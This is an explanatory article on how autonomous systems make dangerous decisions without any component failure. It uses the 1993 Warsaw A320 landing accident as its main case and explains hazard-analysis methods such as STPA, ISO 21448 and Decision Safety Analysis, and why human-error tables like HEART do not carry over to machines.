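# Bad decisions by autonomous systems that have not malfunctioned: analysis, comparison with human operator error, and accountability

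## What it means for a machine to decide badly without breaking down

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but some aircraft functions, some weapons and a growing number of software agents also qualify. These machines sometimes cause accidents because a part breaks, and sometimes because the machine works as designed but takes the wrong action for the situation. Engineers, investigators, regulators and courts have established separate ways of dealing with broken parts and human error. Neither approach suits a machine's bad decisions well, and specialists are still working out how to handle them.

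### Lufthansa flight 2904

The problem is older than driverless cars. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed on runway 11 at Warsaw in heavy rain, with 70 people aboard. Two earlier crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground, so the pilots had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. But the wind had shifted behind them, and they landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot was holding one wing low against the crosswind, so only the right main wheels touched down at first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

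An airliner of this kind uses ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes to stop. The spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so Airbus used software to block them until the aircraft was on the ground, and its engineers had to define "on the ground" in terms a computer could check. The reversers stayed shut until the shock absorbers on both main legs had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes worked only after the wheels on both sides had spun up to four-fifths of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

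At Warsaw none of these conditions was met in time. Leyman (1996) calculated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots the wings still carried about 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59 tonnes, which left little more than 9 tonnes on the wheels. That was too little to compress both legs even with the wings level, and the lightly loaded tyres slid on the water instead of spinning up. The design was circular because the spoilers put weight on the wheels, but the software blocked the spoilers until there was weight on the wheels or the wheels were turning, which on a flooded runway also takes weight.

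The pilot tried the brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down and got no response. Four seconds after this first contact, the crew had the reverser levers at full, also with no effect, and could not override the block. The left landing gear leg compressed nine seconds after first contact, 1,525 metres down the runway, and the spoilers were fully up two seconds later. The wheel brakes began to work about 13 seconds after first contact, and the reversers reached full power at 14 seconds. (Some accounts give the braking delay as four seconds because they count from the compression of the left leg.) When the left leg compressed, 1,275 metres of flooded runway remained, which was not enough to stop. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. The pilot in command and one passenger died, 51 people were seriously injured and five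 had minor injuries.

Polish investigators found that the aircraft had been serviceable. They attributed the accident to the crew, who had continued the landing with too much tailwind, too much speed and a late touchdown when they could still have gone around, and they treated the braking logic as something that had affected the crew's actions. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018), a set of teaching slides from MIT, emphasises the software instead, which "operated exactly as designed" although the aircraft still crashed. The two accounts are compatible. Leyman calculated that if the braking sequence had started at once and nothing else had changed, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, 55 metres short of the end, though his model relied on estimates for some of the aerodynamics. If the aircraft had instead crossed the threshold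 no more than 20 knots above the reference speed, it would have stopped at 2,700 metres. By his calculations, either change alone would have kept the aircraft on the runway, which supports his decision not to single out one cause.

In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gave airlines 18 months to replace the one-stage shock absorbers with two-stage ones, so that the logic would sense the ground sooner. Airbus had issued the second revision of its bulletin describing the new part in June 1993, three months before the accident. The FAA's French counterpart, the DGAC, then required a change to the spoilers in *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996). Airbus's *Safety First* (2010) explains that this function raises the spoilers part of the way when only one main leg is on the ground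 and the crew has selected reverse. Thomas's notes describe the correction as a cut in the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2, but neither directive contains a load figure, so those numbers need confirming.

Making the conditions for "on the ground" easier to satisfy also carries a risk. In March 2008 another Lufthansa A320 touched the runway at Hamburg with its left main wheels during a crosswind landing, and the flight controls switched to ground mode while the aircraft was still in the air. The switch halved the aileron movement available to the pilot, FlightGlobal reported, and German investigators concluded that the loss of lateral control contributed to a wing strike. The Hamburg logic governed the ailerons rather than the brakes, but it made the opposite error to the logic at Warsaw by classifying an airborne aircraft as on the ground.

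### Failure, insufficiency and bad decision

A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as a corroded contact or a line of code that departs from its specification. A component failure happens when a part, which may be software, stops doing what its specification requires. A programming slip can therefore cause a component failure even though nothing physical has broken.

No such failure explains the delay at Warsaw. The sensors correctly showed that the left shock absorber had not compressed and that the wheels were not turning fast enough, and the software processed those inputs as specified. The A320 had a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system does what its specification requires, or performs as well as its makers built it to, but that is not good enough for the situation. This can be a matter of degree. Leyman estimated that the logic would have worked at up to 23 knots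 above normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, leaving a margin of three knots, which he thought too small for gusty weather. Airbus's own manual set a limit of 15 knots, which left a more reasonable margin of eight.

A bad decision is a system's or person's choice of an action that was unsafe in the actual situation, where no component failure caused the choice. It is an event that can result from an insufficiency, which is a lasting property of a design. Every A320 with the original logic had the insufficiency, and these aircraft made thousands of uneventful landings. It led to a dangerous decision only when speed, water and a banked touchdown occurred together. The crew's choice to continue the landing was also a bad decision under this definition, as was the software's withholding of the spoilers and reversers. The definition does not settle who is accountable for either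 decision.

Other cases that engineers describe as "working as designed" are harder to classify. Thomas also uses the Learjet 60 that crashed during a rejected take-off in South Carolina in 2008. Its tyres disintegrated and damaged the sensors that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. The computer therefore registered the aircraft as airborne, blocked reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. It followed its design, but its input came from broken sensors, so the accident falls outside the strict definition. In a Boeing 787, an internal short circuit set off a battery fire. One system was meant to vent the smoke, but another detected the rapid battery discharge and shut down electronics, including the ventilation computer, and smoke entered the cabin. A failed battery cell started the sequence, but the conflict between the two systems came from their design. Real accidents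 often mix the categories this way, so an analyst has to classify each event in the sequence rather than the accident as a whole.

The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and for hazards that arise without one, both published by ISO, the international standards body. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It includes both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as those in software, and applies on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cases where that assumption is false. It defines the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign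 that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

Neither kind of insufficiency does any harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a motorway sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's weakness at telling signs from vehicles, and the trigger is the set of circumstances that lead it to misread this sign. ISO also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be watching the automation, but leaves cyberattacks to a separate standard.

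ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, but it keeps the two apart because their remedies differ. An engineer can find a component failure by comparing the part with its specification, but an insufficiency passes that comparison and shows up only when someone compares the specification, or the limits of the technology, with real-world conditions. ISO's vocabulary reflects this difficulty by calling a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to dangerous behaviour.

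### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

A person or computer controlling a vehicle works in a continuous loop of sensing the surroundings, interpreting them, deciding what to do, acting, and sensing the results. Thomas draws this loop in control engineering terms. A controller receives feedback, uses it to update a process model (what the controller takes to be the state of the world it is controlling), applies some procedure for choosing, and issues commands. The same diagram applies to computers and human operators, so an analyst can ask where in the loop a decision went wrong in either case.

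A controller can describe a situation correctly and still choose the wrong action. At Warsaw, two controllers had opposite process models of the same aircraft. The software treated it as not yet landed, while the crew, according to the Polish investigators, had the false impression that both main landing gear legs were on the ground. The software was right that the legs were not both carrying weight. It went wrong at the next step because the designers had required full contact on both sides, or fast-turning wheels, before it would do anything to stop the aircraft.

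The degree of automation determines who performs each part of the loop. ISO uses the industry's six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The table restates ISO's division of roles in terms of the loop for three of these levels.

| Part of the loop | Manual (level 0) | Supervised (level 2) | Autonomous (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Driver | System and driver, in parallel | System |
| Understanding | Driver | System and driver, in parallel | System |
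| Deciding | Driver | System chooses steering and speed; driver chooses whether to intervene | System |
| Acting | Driver | System, unless the driver takes over | System |
| Dealing with trouble | Driver | Driver | System |

Most of the difficulty is in the middle column. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but ISO makes the driver responsible for watching for objects and events and responding to them. This makes the driver a supervisor, someone expected to watch an autonomous system and intervene when it goes wrong. At level 3, which the table omits, the system does all the driving within set conditions, but the user, who may be occupied with something else, has to be ready to take over. At level 4 the system must bring itself to a safe state without help, but only inside its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for.

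The loop shows who does the work but not who is in charge, and older forms of transport offer a better model for that. A pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. A ship's master can make the decisions that safety requires, even against the owner's wishes. A car driver holds no comparable office, but traffic law has traditionally expected the driver to keep the vehicle under control at all times. All three have executive control, which here means the authority and practical ability to choose what a system does next.

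Automation can separate the two halves of executive control, authority and practical ability. The pilot in command of flight 2904 had the authority, but he sat in the right-hand seat checking a colleague who was flying from the left, and the investigators thought he had allowed that colleague too much independence. For nine seconds after the aircraft first touched the runway, neither pilot could deploy the spoilers or the reversers, because the software controlled them. Operator error means an unsafe act or omission by the person who holds executive control. Continuing the approach was therefore operator error, but the missing reverse thrust was not, since the crew had asked for it and could do no more.

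The driver of a supervised car keeps authority over the driving but loses more of the practical ability to control it the longer they are inattentive. When a car is fully autonomous, only the machine has that ability, and there may be nobody on board with any authority over the driving.

### Why the problem fell between two disciplines

Reliability engineers study how parts break and how to keep one broken part from disabling the whole system. Thomas lists the sort of checks that a system like the A320's goes through. The hardware has duplicate computers and duplicate sensors for weight on wheels and wheel speed. Testers disable one sensor, then one computer, and see whether the system keeps working. They also verify that the software responds within a set number of milliseconds and that a single bad sensor cannot open the reversers in flight. The list is his own outline, not a record of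 Airbus's test programme, but it illustrates how reliability engineers think. Every check looks for the effects of a fault or a delay, and none starts from an aircraft that has landed with every sensor reading correctly and the brakes still locked out.

Redundancy does not help here either, because duplicate sensors protect against one of them being wrong. At Warsaw, extra sensors would also have correctly shown that the left leg had not compressed, and the reversers would have stayed shut. According to Thomas, the problem was hard to find by looking at any one part because it lay in the combination of the software's conditions, the stiffness of the landing gear, the crosswind technique and the water.

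Human factors researchers study the people involved in accidents, including their attention, training and fatigue, the layout of the cockpit, and the ways they misread a situation or carry out the wrong action. In the Warsaw accident, the pilots had switched off the weather radar, had talked about the wind without acting on it, and did not respond to a display that showed the tailwind over the limit. Researchers have well-developed terms for errors like these. When they turned to automation, they mostly asked how the machine helped or confused the human, and treated the software's own misjudgement as part of the setting in which people worked.

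The Polish findings likewise attribute "incorrect decisions" to the crew and "design features" to the aircraft. This wording was natural in 1993 and is still defensible for a fixed interlock. It becomes awkward when the machine chooses its speed, its lane and when to brake, because a list of design features leaves out most of its driving decisions.

A third approach is to look past the machine and its operator to the organisations behind them. In the 787 case, according to the findings Thomas quotes, US investigators blamed Boeing for omitting a design requirement and the FAA for not noticing the omission. Thomas says the engineers had diligently followed every standard process and the regulator had checked that they did, yet both missed it. If he is right, more diligence with the same methods would not have been enough.

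### Written rules and learned behaviour

The A320's rule for releasing the thrust reversers is short. Anyone with the flight recorder data can tell which condition held them back and the second at which it was met. Saying that the machine decided is shorthand here, because Airbus's engineers had decided years earlier how the system would treat all landings, and the computer applied their decision to this one. An investigator can ask who set the threshold and what they knew about wet runways. Thomas cites earlier research that traced most software-related accidents to flawed requirements of this kind rather than coding errors.

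When a system learns its behaviour from data, engineers choose the training examples, the measure of success and the structure of the model. A training procedure then adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rule that links a certain pattern of light to the label "pedestrian". Suppose the braking system in ISO's road-sign example had learned to recognise vehicles this way. Its makers could replay the images and reproduce the mistake, but they would find no line in the code that equates the sign with a car. Here "the machine decided" has a stronger meaning, that no person made this decision, even in general form. It does not mean that the machine intended anything, and people still chose the data and judged the result good enough to release.

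Component failure is also harder to define when a system learns, because a part fails by departing from its specification, and "detect pedestrians" is more a goal than a specification. If a maker accepts a detector that finds 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians, the one it misses is a performance insufficiency and not a failure, because the detector has performed as well as its maker built it to. ISO expressly places the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within ISO 21448, and adds that poor perception, fragility when sensor inputs vary and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms matter particularly where a system uses machine learning. Many automated vehicles combine learned perception with at least some hand-written rules about what to do next, so both senses of "decided" can apply to a single accident.

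### Who has to deal with it

Before anyone is hurt, safety engineers have to search for situations in which a working system would act dangerously. Hazard analysis methods such as the one Thomas teaches exist for this purpose. After an accident, investigators have to explain a decision that no broken part caused, and they depend on what the machine recorded. At Warsaw, the recorders showed the state of each landing gear leg second by second, which is why the nine-second delay is beyond dispute.

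A regulator has to decide whether a design that meets its specification is nevertheless unsafe, and can expect objections. When the FAA proposed the new shock absorbers, one commenter objected that the old ones did not affect airworthiness as long as airlines operated the aircraft within its certification standards, and that the new ones served only passenger comfort. Another pointed out that the same combination of circumstances was unlikely to recur. The FAA agreed that a recurrence was unlikely but still found that an unsafe condition existed. It also acted before the French authority had issued a parallel order, although the aircraft was French.

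When courts decide who pays, it matters a great deal whether the flaw lay in one defective unit, in the design that every unit shares, or in the conduct of the person at the controls. Proof that the software did exactly what its designers intended is a good answer to a claim that a particular aircraft or car left the factory defective, but it helps a claimant who argues that the design itself was dangerous.

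## Finding dangerous decisions before the system is put to use

Most of the methods engineers use to search a design for danger are between 50 and 70 years old. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that they rest on the assumption that accidents happen because something fails, an assumption that suited valves, pumps and relays. Both her own method and a newer one from the University of York, as well as the car industry's standard ISO 21448, are meant to do without that assumption, in different ways.

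### Why the older methods miss a bad decision

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, then traces the consequences. For the A320 at Warsaw, the list would include a wheel-speed sensor that stops reporting and a hydraulic valve that sticks, but not a sensor that correctly reports slow wheels.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the accident back to its causes. The analyst puts the accident at the top, joins its possible causes with AND and OR gates, and works down to events with a known probability, which are usually failures of parts. If an accident requires two sensors to fail on the same flight, and each fails on one flight in 10,000, the tree gives a probability of one in 100 million, as long as the failures are independent.

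An analyst can add a box for "software withholds the spoilers on a wet runway", but has to think of it unaided and then give it a probability. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches Leveson's alternative, object that the arithmetic works only for events that are statistically random, and that software behaviour is not. The arithmetic also assumes that parts act the same way alone as they do together, with no feedback between them. The A320's braking logic was circular, so its design already violated that assumption.

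One of their examples involves US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Even a flawless FMEA of that aircraft could omit this substitution.

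The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry has used for about 60 years, comes closer to finding dangerous decisions that involve no malfunction. A team goes through the plant looking for deviations from the intended design, such as no flow where there should be some, whether or not a part has failed. The method therefore gives the team little help when the intended design is itself the problem.

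### STPA, step by step

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a loss of control, in which the people and machines that were supposed to keep the system within safe limits did not. A failed part is only one way this can happen. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis built on that model. Leveson and Thomas teach it in four steps, using the automatic wheel brakes of an airliner as the example.

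The analyst first lists the losses that people want to prevent, such as death, injury or damage to the aircraft, and then identifies the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One example is "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". "Brake failure" doesn't qualify as a hazard because it describes a single part, and starting with it would limit the search to things that break. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint. If too little deceleration after landing is a hazard, the constraint is that the aircraft must slow at a specified rate within a specified number of seconds of touching down.

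The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Air traffic control sits above the crew, the crew above the brake controller, and the brake controller above the brakes. Commands run down and feedback runs up. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that gets no feedback about the thing it has to make decisions about. A downward arrow means only that a command can be sent, not that anyone will obey it.

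Then the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for unsafe control actions, which come in four types.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| It is missing | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the system |
| It is present | Braking during a normal take-off |
| It is too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too many seconds after touchdown |
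| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, goes under "present". Every entry has to state the context, because a command that was unsafe in all circumstances would not have been included in the design. The analyst lists an unsafe command even if a backup might catch it, since STPA is a worst-case analysis. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this claim does not extend to the contexts. An analyst can fill in all four rows and still miss a context such as a wet runway.

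The last step is to work out why each unsafe control action might occur. The controller may have broken or lost power. Its procedure for choosing commands may be wrong. Another controller may have sent it a bad command. Or its process model may not match reality, because feedback was wrong, late or missing, or because the controller misinterpreted correct feedback. The analyst also looks for reasons a safe command might not be carried out, such as a stuck valve.

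The automatic brakes might not come on after landing because the process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has already stopped. This can happen when the wheel-speed signal drops briefly to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The process model might also wrongly show that the aircraft is still flying, because the wheels are sliding on water, filtering delays the speed signal, or a crosswind landing has produced conflicting signals from the landing gear. The analyst lists these causes alongside a failed sensor and has to deal with all of them.

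The scenario closely resembles the Warsaw accident, which Leveson and Thomas already knew about and describe in their opening chapter. Their example shows that an STPA analysis can include such a scenario, but not that the A320's designers would have thought of it.

The handbook also gives an example of a wrong process model from outside aviation's better-known accidents, the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs had very sensitive touchdown sensors, which produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. According to the handbook, the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

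The same diagram includes human operators, with a mental model in place of the computer's stored variables. The crew have their own unsafe control actions, such as leaving the brake controller on when it is behaving abnormally or switching it off when they need its anti-skid function. Leveson reports that companies find the shared diagram useful because both software engineers and human factors specialists can read it.

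Leveson identifies two differences between human and automated controllers. People who supervise an automatic controller need a model of the automation as well as one of the aircraft or car, and either model can be wrong. People also change their methods. A cruise control may set the throttle in proportion to the gap between actual and desired speed, and it will keep doing so until someone updates it, whereas a driver who sees ice or is late will act differently. This makes the causes of human error harder to list in advance than those of software error, because an analyst can at least read the software. Reading the software helps less when a machine has learned its behaviour from data.

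### One robot at a blind corner

STPA analysts are told to describe an unsafe control action by the true state of the world, and to leave the controller's picture of the world until the next step. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, put the two side by side from the start. They had noticed that research on checking autonomous decisions mostly assumes that somebody already knows what safe behaviour is. Their process, Decision Safety Analysis, is meant to find that out, and it has five steps:

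1. Identify the features of the surroundings that matter to the decision. For a driverless shuttle about to enter a British roundabout, a cyclist coming from the right matters and a pedestrian 20 metres behind does not.
2. Find the points at which the machine has to decide, and list its options. There are usually few, because it can change only its own speed and direction.
3. Combine every option with the true state of the world and with the state that the machine has registered, which the researchers call its belief.
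4. Work out what would happen in each case, and write down the hazardous ones in a fixed form: what the machine is doing, what is around it, and what it decides.
5. Find ways to prevent the hazardous cases or make them less harmful.

The team tried this on small robots that deliver parcels inside a university building. In their main example, a robot with an object in its path can carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. There may or may not be a blind corner ahead, and the robot may or may not have registered one. Combining the four options with the two states of the world and the two beliefs gives 16 cases.

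| Option | Corner, and robot registers it | Corner, but robot misses it | No corner, but robot registers one | No corner, and robot registers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous | Hazardous | Safe, but indicates a planning bug | Correct |
| Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but indicates a planning bug | Safe, but indicates a planning bug |
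| Take another route | Correct | Safe, for the wrong reason | Safe, but indicates a planning bug | Not in the published extract |
| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe because sudden | Not in the published extract |

Four cases are hazardous and a fifth may be. Of the two that the extract leaves out, an unnecessary detour is presumably harmless, while an unnecessary stop should be potentially unsafe for the same reason as the case beside it. In two of the four hazardous cases, the robot registers the corner correctly but carries on anyway, so better sensors would not help. In one case, the robot misses the corner but happens to choose another route, so a tester who looked only at outcomes would mark it as a pass.

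The researchers derived six safety requirements from the table. One requires the robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second at a blind corner, and another requires the building's control system to enforce lower speeds at corners. The building's system can account for walls but not for a bag left beside a desk, so the robot must also detect when its depth camera cannot see as far as usual. The table rates slowing down as still hazardous, which leaves open whether 0.25 metres per second is slow enough, and the researchers accept that setting such limits needs more work. Another requirement, "The robot shall not falsely detect the presence of blind corners", is absolute, and no real detector is likely to meet it.

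The number of cases also grows quickly. Each extra yes-or-no feature of the surroundings multiplies it by four, so two features give 64 cases and five give 4,096. Osborne and colleagues limit the work by dropping the safe cases and carrying out a detailed HAZOP only on the parts of the decision that could lead to a hazardous one. They arrived at 32 requirements for the whole robot system. They then did a full HAZOP as a check, which ran to 834 lines and produced no further requirements for the robots. This is encouraging, but the same team did both analyses, on one robot system in a building they could largely control. The method also depends, as they say, on a complete description of where the machine will operate, because the table will omit any feature, such as a glass door, that nobody has listed.

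### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 explicitly covers scenarios that nobody has listed. The first version (ISO, 2019) sorted driving scenarios into four areas, which the 2022 edition keeps. Area 1 contains scenarios that the engineers know about and the vehicle handles safely. Area 2 contains known scenarios that are hazardous. Area 3 contains hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, and area 4 contains unknown scenarios that are safe and need no work.

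At the start of a project, areas 2 and 3 are usually too large. Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the vehicle or restricting where and how it may drive, which turns hazardous scenarios into safe ones. They shrink area 3 by searching for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. Each one they find moves into area 2, where they can address it. A combination of circumstances like the one at Warsaw stays in area 3 until somebody thinks of it or it causes an accident.

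To find triggering conditions, ISO has engineers examine the planning software, the sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. Sometimes harm requires several conditions at once. In one of ISO's examples, a car that steers itself on motorways has a sensing weakness that can put it on the wrong path, and the camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention also has a weakness. Someone can be hurt only if separate conditions trigger both weaknesses while the driver is inattentive.

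No search removes every hazard, so engineers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. An acceptance criterion may be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or it may be a comparison. For example, ISO suggests that engineers could compare the effect of an unwanted correction by a lane-keeping system with that of a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with.

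For known scenarios, the calculation is a sum. The engineer multiplies how often the vehicle meets each scenario by the probability that it then makes a dangerous decision, and adds up the results:

rate of dangerous decisions = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. The last scenario resembles the fatal collision at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

| Scenario | Encounters per million km (f) | Probability of a dangerous decision (p) | Dangerous decisions per million km |
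|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist appears from behind a parked van | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Road sign that looks like a vehicle | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian pushing a bicycle across an unlit road | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.12 |

If the criterion is 0.1 per million kilometres, this vehicle fails. The rarest scenario contributes five-sixths of the total. Halving the error probability in that scenario, to 1 in 40, would reduce the total to 0.07 and leave a margin of 0.03 for scenarios that nobody has identified.

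A vehicle with an acceptable total risk must also meet a further condition, which *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes from the standard: no known scenario may create an unreasonable risk for specific road users. In the improved vehicle, a pedestrian with a bicycle on an unlit road would still face a 1 in 40 chance of a dangerous decision. That risk would be hard to call reasonable, even though the situation is rare.

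The allowance for unknown scenarios is much harder to check. The obvious way is to drive the system and count its dangerous decisions. A limit of 0.03 per million kilometres allows an average of one every 33 million kilometres. If dangerous decisions occur at random at a steady rate, a tester would have to drive about three times that distance, or 100 million kilometres, on representative roads without a single one to be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit. A substantial change to the software would call at least some of that evidence into question.

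According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation*, it is infeasible to drive an automated vehicle far enough to test directly whether it meets a limit on harm, so the paper divides the risk into parts. Suppose that one in every 100 needless emergency stops leads to a collision. A limit of one such collision per 10 million kilometres then allows one needless stop per 100,000 kilometres, which testers can check in 300,000 kilometres. But this shorter test relies on the figure of one in 100. If the true figure is one in ten, the vehicle can pass the test and still cause ten times as many collisions as the limit allows.

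Because of such uncertainties, the work continues after the vehicle goes on sale. The standard's 2022 edition added a clause on operation, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate as one of the tasks. ISO is revising the standard and had reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

### Why human error tables do not carry over

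Human reliability analysts, many of them in the nuclear industry, already estimate how likely a person is to get a task wrong, and it would be convenient to use the same approach for machines. One of their simplest methods is HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams published in the 1980s.

The analyst first picks the closest match from a short list of generic tasks. A routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill has a nominal error probability of 0.02, with a range from 0.007 to 0.045. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely, each of which has a maximum multiplier. A shortage of time to notice and correct errors can multiply the probability by up to 11. Finally the analyst judges how much of that maximum applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the answer is 0.4, the calculation is:

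multiplier = (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5

error probability = 0.02 × 5 = 0.1

So the operator would make a mistake about one time in ten. The result is sensitive to the analyst's judgement, because raising the proportion from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the probability to 0.14. Each further condition multiplies the probability again. If the important signal is also hard to pick out from the background, which has a maximum multiplier of 10, and the analyst puts the proportion at 0.2, the probability rises by a factor of 2.8, from 0.1 to 0.28.

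An error probability such as 0.1 makes sense for people because their errors vary between people and from day to day. If 1,000 drivers meet the same awkward junction, perhaps 100 get it wrong, and on another day many of those 100 would get it right. If 1,000 cars running identical software met that junction in identical light and traffic, they would all get it right or all get it wrong. In practice, sensor noise and small differences in timing blur this pattern, and some systems include an element of chance, but the pattern is still very different from the human one. For the machine, an error probability of 0.1 means that about one in ten of the situations the analyst has grouped as "this junction" leads to an error. Every car with that software will repeat the error whenever one of those situations recurs.

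A second opinion is worth less when it comes from a copy of the same system. If two people each miss a hazard one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. Two copies of the same software with the same individual miss rate and the same inputs both miss it one time in ten, because they fail in the same cases.

The multipliers do not transfer to software either, because Williams chose them for people, who get rushed, bored and confused. Software does not, but a change in a scene too small for a person to notice may turn a correct decision into a wrong one. A multiplier of 11 cannot describe an error that goes from never happening to always happening. A software update can also change the whole pattern of errors overnight, whereas data on human error stay useful for decades because people change slowly.

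Leveson and Thomas hold that human error is not random in the required sense either. Leveson argues that modern operators do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system, often as a result of poor information from the automation. HEART's conditions are partly meant to allow for this. But a designer cannot tell from a multiplier for poor feedback which piece of feedback is missing, whereas STPA might help identify it.

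### How well STPA works, and what it leaves out

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all comparisons so far, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. They point to workshop presentations to support this but name no studies. Eight years later, Leveson is more cautious, writing that there have been very few scientific comparisons, that many of the published ones set HAZOP experts against STPA beginners, and that the systems analysed were often very simple.

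The comparison she rates most highly is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into service and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had not identified the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit, the methanator, shut down. An STPA team then analysed the same system using only the information available before it started up, without knowing about the fire. With less than half the people and less than half the time, this team found the causes of the fire and the right corrections. It also found unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback and conflicts between controllers that the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

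The blinding makes this a better test than most, but it covered only one plant, and the choice of plant favoured STPA. The researchers chose a system in which the HAZOP was already known to have missed a serious hazard, so STPA could only match it or do better on that hazard. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had caught the important hazard, to see whether STPA would have caught it too. John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, appears to have been one of the researchers, and Leveson developed the method she is assessing. The study is good evidence that STPA can find hazards of this kind where a competent HAZOP does not, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

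Another criticism of STPA is that it does not produce probabilities. An analyst can finish with hundreds of unsafe control actions and no indication of which are likely, and a regulator gets no figure for judging whether the product is safe enough. Leveson replies that such a figure would be meaningless, because nobody has a failure rate for a forgotten requirement, and adding up the failure rates of the parts leaves out accidents in which no part failed. Leveson therefore defines risk by how strongly the controls enforce the safety constraints. Analysts can also rank their results by the losses they lead to, according to the handbook, since every unsafe control action is linked to a loss.

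Even when a machine's response is fixed, the conditions that provoke it have a frequency, so the reply is right about forgotten requirements but incomplete. Airports record crosswinds and wet runways, and fleet operators record how often their cars meet cyclists. An engineer who can afford to fix only ten of 200 problems needs to know these frequencies, because ranking by severity alone will not help much if most of the 200 could kill someone. Some users of STPA have started to add their own rankings. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) applies one to electric vertical-takeoff aircraft and cites earlier work that used the risk priority number from FMEA for the same purpose.

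It is probably more natural to use STPA to find scenarios and the ISO sum to weigh them. The car industry already has a link between the two, since the ISO standard lists the STPA handbook in its bibliography. Combining them still gives no probability for anything both analyses missed.

### Controllers that learn

Most of these methods date from when people wrote the rules a machine used to make decisions. Recent work tries to adapt them to controllers that learn how to decide through training instead. *RL-STPA* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to control something by trial and error, guided by rewards. It observes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto the parts of a conventional system but need reinterpreting for a trained network.

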